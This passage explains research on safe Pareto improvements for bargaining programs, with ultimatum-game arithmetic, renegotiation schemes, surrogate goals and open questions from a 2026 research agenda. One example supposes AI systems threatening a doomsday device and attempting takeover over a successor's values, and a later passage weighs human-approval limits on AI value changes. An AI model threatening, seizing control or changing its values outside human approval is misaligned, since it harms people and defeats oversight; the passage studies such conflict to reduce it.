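*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses both gaps for players who submit programs that can read each other. As in DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining, the players need not reach an equilibrium. Each submits the program that looks best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

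Macé and colleagues explain the reasoning with a game called Costly War. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, can divide a territory worth 100 units however they like. If they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50 units on average. Each may demand the whole territory because it expects the other to give in.

Suppose each country can also propose a replacement for the war, which takes effect only if both propose the same one. For example, both might propose to walk away with nothing. Suppose too that each country bargains as it would have without the replacement. Then neither country can lose by making the proposal, because the replacement makes no difference if they reach a deal and gives each country 0 instead of −50 if they don't.

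A *renegotiation program* puts this into code. It contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other player's program also renegotiates. If not, run the default program.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both players' rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, do what the default program would have done.

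The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, the systems make the same demands, but when these clash, both attempt a takeover without the device, which is still a conflict but a less destructive one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player never loses by turning its program into a renegotiation program, as long as the other player doesn't punish it for doing so. If the two players' renegotiation rules produce the same improvement, both players end up at least as well off; otherwise the outcome stays the same. Punishment seems pointless, because a renegotiation program treats opponents who don't renegotiate exactly as its default program would.

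### Sets of acceptable outcomes

This still requires both players to propose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of a failed bargain. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-best within the overlap, much as cooperative oracles do with fair sets. The players need to use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because they could reach the same outcomes under another rule by announcing different sets.

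Adding outcomes to the set a program accepts can lower its player's payoff. Suppose the programs in the $10 game would otherwise settle on averages of $3 for the Proposer and 50 cents for the Responder. If the Proposer's program also accepted $1 each, the rule might pick that instead, and the Proposer would lose $2. But if the Proposer would otherwise get nothing with a different Responder, accepting $1 each would gain it $1. A program's set therefore has to depend on the program it is facing.

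DiGiovanni and colleagues base their solution on what they call the *Pareto meet minimum*, following the economist Matthew Rabin. To find it, take all the outcomes on the Pareto frontier and note the lowest payoff that each player gets in any of them. With offers from $1 to $9, this is $1 for each player. Each program first works out what both players would get without any additions to its set. It then adds every outcome that meets two conditions:

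- The other player gets exactly what it would have got anyway, or its Pareto meet minimum if that is higher.
- The program's own player gets at least what it would have got anyway, and at least its own Pareto meet minimum.

If both players would otherwise get nothing, the Proposer adds all outcomes that give the Responder exactly $1 and the Proposer between $1 and $9. The Responder adds all outcomes that give the Proposer exactly $1 and the Responder between $1 and $9. The only outcome they both add is $1 each. If the Proposer would otherwise get $3 and the Responder 50 cents, the Proposer adds only outcomes that give it at least $3, and the Responder adds only outcomes that give the Proposer exactly $3. The Proposer ends up with $3 and the Responder with $1, so the Responder gains 50 cents and the Proposer loses nothing.

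The Proposer doesn't add a fallback that gives the Responder more than $1, because that would reward the Responder for refusing. If the Proposer accepted $5 each after a failed bargain, a Responder that might have settled for $1 would have a reason to refuse. A $1 fallback creates no such reason, because it is no better for the Responder than giving in completely.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that making these additions to any program a player might consider never lowers the payoff that player expects. If both players make the additions, each gets at least its Pareto meet minimum. Because the proof doesn't show that the additions raise a player's expected payoff, this guarantee also depends on players choosing the larger set when they are indifferent.

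### What the guarantee assumes, and why it can't be higher

Players cannot count on more than the Pareto meet minimum because they may be as stubborn about the fallback as they were about the original deal. Suppose each player is almost certain that the other will accept about $1 in the renegotiation. Each then includes only outcomes that leave the other with about $1, so both end up with about $1. These beliefs are consistent with all the assumptions. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that more rounds of renegotiation don't rule this out. Both players' payoffs can rise in every round and still finish arbitrarily close to the minimum.

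The result assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and that each can verify what the other's program will do. They must also commit independently, so neither can influence the other by announcing a commitment first. Each must also be certain that the other won't respond to the added outcomes by becoming less generous.

The independence assumption in Macé and colleagues' proof requires each player either to believe that its own commitment is negligible evidence about the other's, or to ignore such evidence, as a CDT agent would. Two LDT players who run similar procedures may do neither, in which case the proof does not apply. A link between their choices could help if each is more likely to accept a fallback when the other does, but it could hurt if each is more likely to raise its demands when the other makes a clash less harmful.

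### How much would it save in the ultimatum game?

In the ultimatum game, the value of the guarantee depends on which offers the rules allow and how much a refusal costs.

| Possible offers | Each player gets after a refusal | Pareto meet minimum | Saving for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 to $9 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| $0 to $10 | −$20 | $0 | $20 |
| $1 to $9 | −$20 | $1 | $21 |

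If any split is possible, a player's worst efficient outcome is for the other to take all $10. The player would also get nothing from a refusal, so the guarantee adds nothing. If offers must be between $1 and $9, the guarantee secures $1 for each player. The players could get this amount on average by agreeing on an offer of $5 that the Responder accepts 20% of the time.

Suppose that a refusal also costs each player $20, as a strike or a lawsuit might. The efficient outcomes are the same nine deals as before, so the Pareto meet minimum is still $1. But a failed bargain would now leave each player with −$20, so the guarantee saves them $42 in total. If they can agree to waive the penalty, they can reach $1 each in the same way as before. If they can't, the Responder has to accept the $5 offer 84% of the time, which gives each player 0.84 × $5 − 0.16 × $20 = $1 on average.

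Each player's minimum doesn't depend on how bad a refusal is, so every extra dollar of damage from a refusal adds a dollar to the saving. The players also don't have to compare their utilities or choose between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because each player's minimum depends only on how that player ranks the efficient outcomes.

The guarantee is much weaker than what the 2013 schemes for players with different ideas of fairness can achieve. In Armstrong's variant, two players with equal claims fall to $1 each only if both claim $9. Macé and colleagues note that Yudkowsky's scheme already secured the Pareto meet minimum when both players used it, but without a proof that each would choose to use it. They prove this under their stated assumptions. Their result doesn't favor any of the nine deals, because each gives both players at least $1.

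### Does a cheaper clash invite bolder demands?

A safe improvement helps if the players' demands stay the same, but a player who knows that a clash will be cheap may demand more. Take the version with offers from $1 to $9 and a $20 penalty, and suppose a player is sure of $5 if it proposes an even split. If it thinks the other side will yield to a demand for $9 with probability p, it gains by insisting if

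9p − 20(1 − p) > 5, or p > 25/29,

which is about 86%. If a clash instead gives it $1, it gains by insisting if

9p + (1 − p) > 5, or p > 1/2.

A player who thinks p is 70% would therefore settle for $5 without the guarantee and insist on $9 with it. If both players reason this way, they get $1 each instead of $5 each, so the guarantee leaves them worse off even though it improves the outcome of every clash.

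The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Participation independence, under which a player demands no more than it would have if the other side had stayed out, doesn't fully prevent it. A player may demand $9 from everyone because it expects most opponents to participate. The agenda also considers *foreknowledge independence*, which requires a player to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't participate. The player would then ask for $5. Some researchers consider this condition important, but the agenda says the argument for it is less clear.

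Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the problem by rescaling all of a player's payoffs together. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The drivers agree to play a substitute game in which every payoff is half the original plus 2.5. A crash then gives each driver −2, and nobody does worse in any outcome. Going straight is as tempting as before because each driver's payoffs keep the same relative spacing. This substitution is possible because the drivers can pay each other and because the game has another option that creates more total value, though the player who has it would never choose it voluntarily.

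The $10 game has no such spare value. The deals at $1 and $9 are already on the Pareto frontier, so both must stay the same. A proportional rule that keeps two of a player's payoffs the same must keep all of them the same, including the $0 from a refusal.

The players can get around this by involving an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can almost always find a safe improvement by selling an outsider a contract that depends on how they bargain, unless the total payoff is the same in every outcome. In the $10 game, the players could commit to always collecting the $10 and hold a mock negotiation to decide who gets it. If they reach a deal, they divide the money as agreed, and if the negotiation ends in a refusal, the outsider gets all $10. An outsider who expects a refusal 30% of the time would pay up to $3 for this contract in advance, and the players could keep $1.50 each.

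This fixed payment doesn't make insisting on $9 safer, and on average the players together get the full $10. But they would have to agree on how to divide the $3, and the outsider could profit by bribing one of them to refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume the players adopt the scheme jointly, without explaining why each would choose to join.

### What the 2026 agenda leaves open

The Center's agenda, published in April 2026, lists several weaknesses in the result by DiGiovanni and colleagues. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the work, noticed that their program offers its fallback to any opponent that renegotiates, even one that becomes stricter in response. In the $10 game, a Responder could hold out for $8 in the renegotiation and still collect $1 if the Proposer didn't agree. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the assumption that opponents won't punish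 the added outcomes becomes less plausible. The Center thinks that offering the fallback only to opponents that don't become stricter would solve the problem, but it has not yet confirmed this formally.

Opponents may also check only whether a player uses safe improvements, and demand more from anyone who does. As with Yudkowsky's rule, a program's conditions don't deter opponents who haven't read them.

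The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds even if players don't commit independently, but the Center still has to check what happens when one agent announces its commitment first. Advanced AI systems might respond both to a commitment and to the beliefs or decision theory behind it.

Another open question is whether agents need to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in situations that never arise. A *surrogate goal* might make this unnecessary. An agent gives its successor an extra goal, such as preventing some otherwise harmless event, so that others can threaten this goal instead of something the agent originally cared about. Carrying out such a threat does less real damage. Others would only have to verify that the successor has the new goal. But this may work only if the agent adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

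A safe improvement beats the players' default strategies, but Oesterheld has raised the more basic question of whether it also beats every other strategy they could have chosen. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to avoid this problem by starting from any program a player might consider, instead of a particular default.

The agenda also warns that early decisions could rule out safe improvements. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but isn't confident enough to rely on this. It plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would prevent safe improvements.

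Even if researchers settle all these questions, two players who each insist on $9 could still end up with $1 each and no agreed way to divide the other $8.
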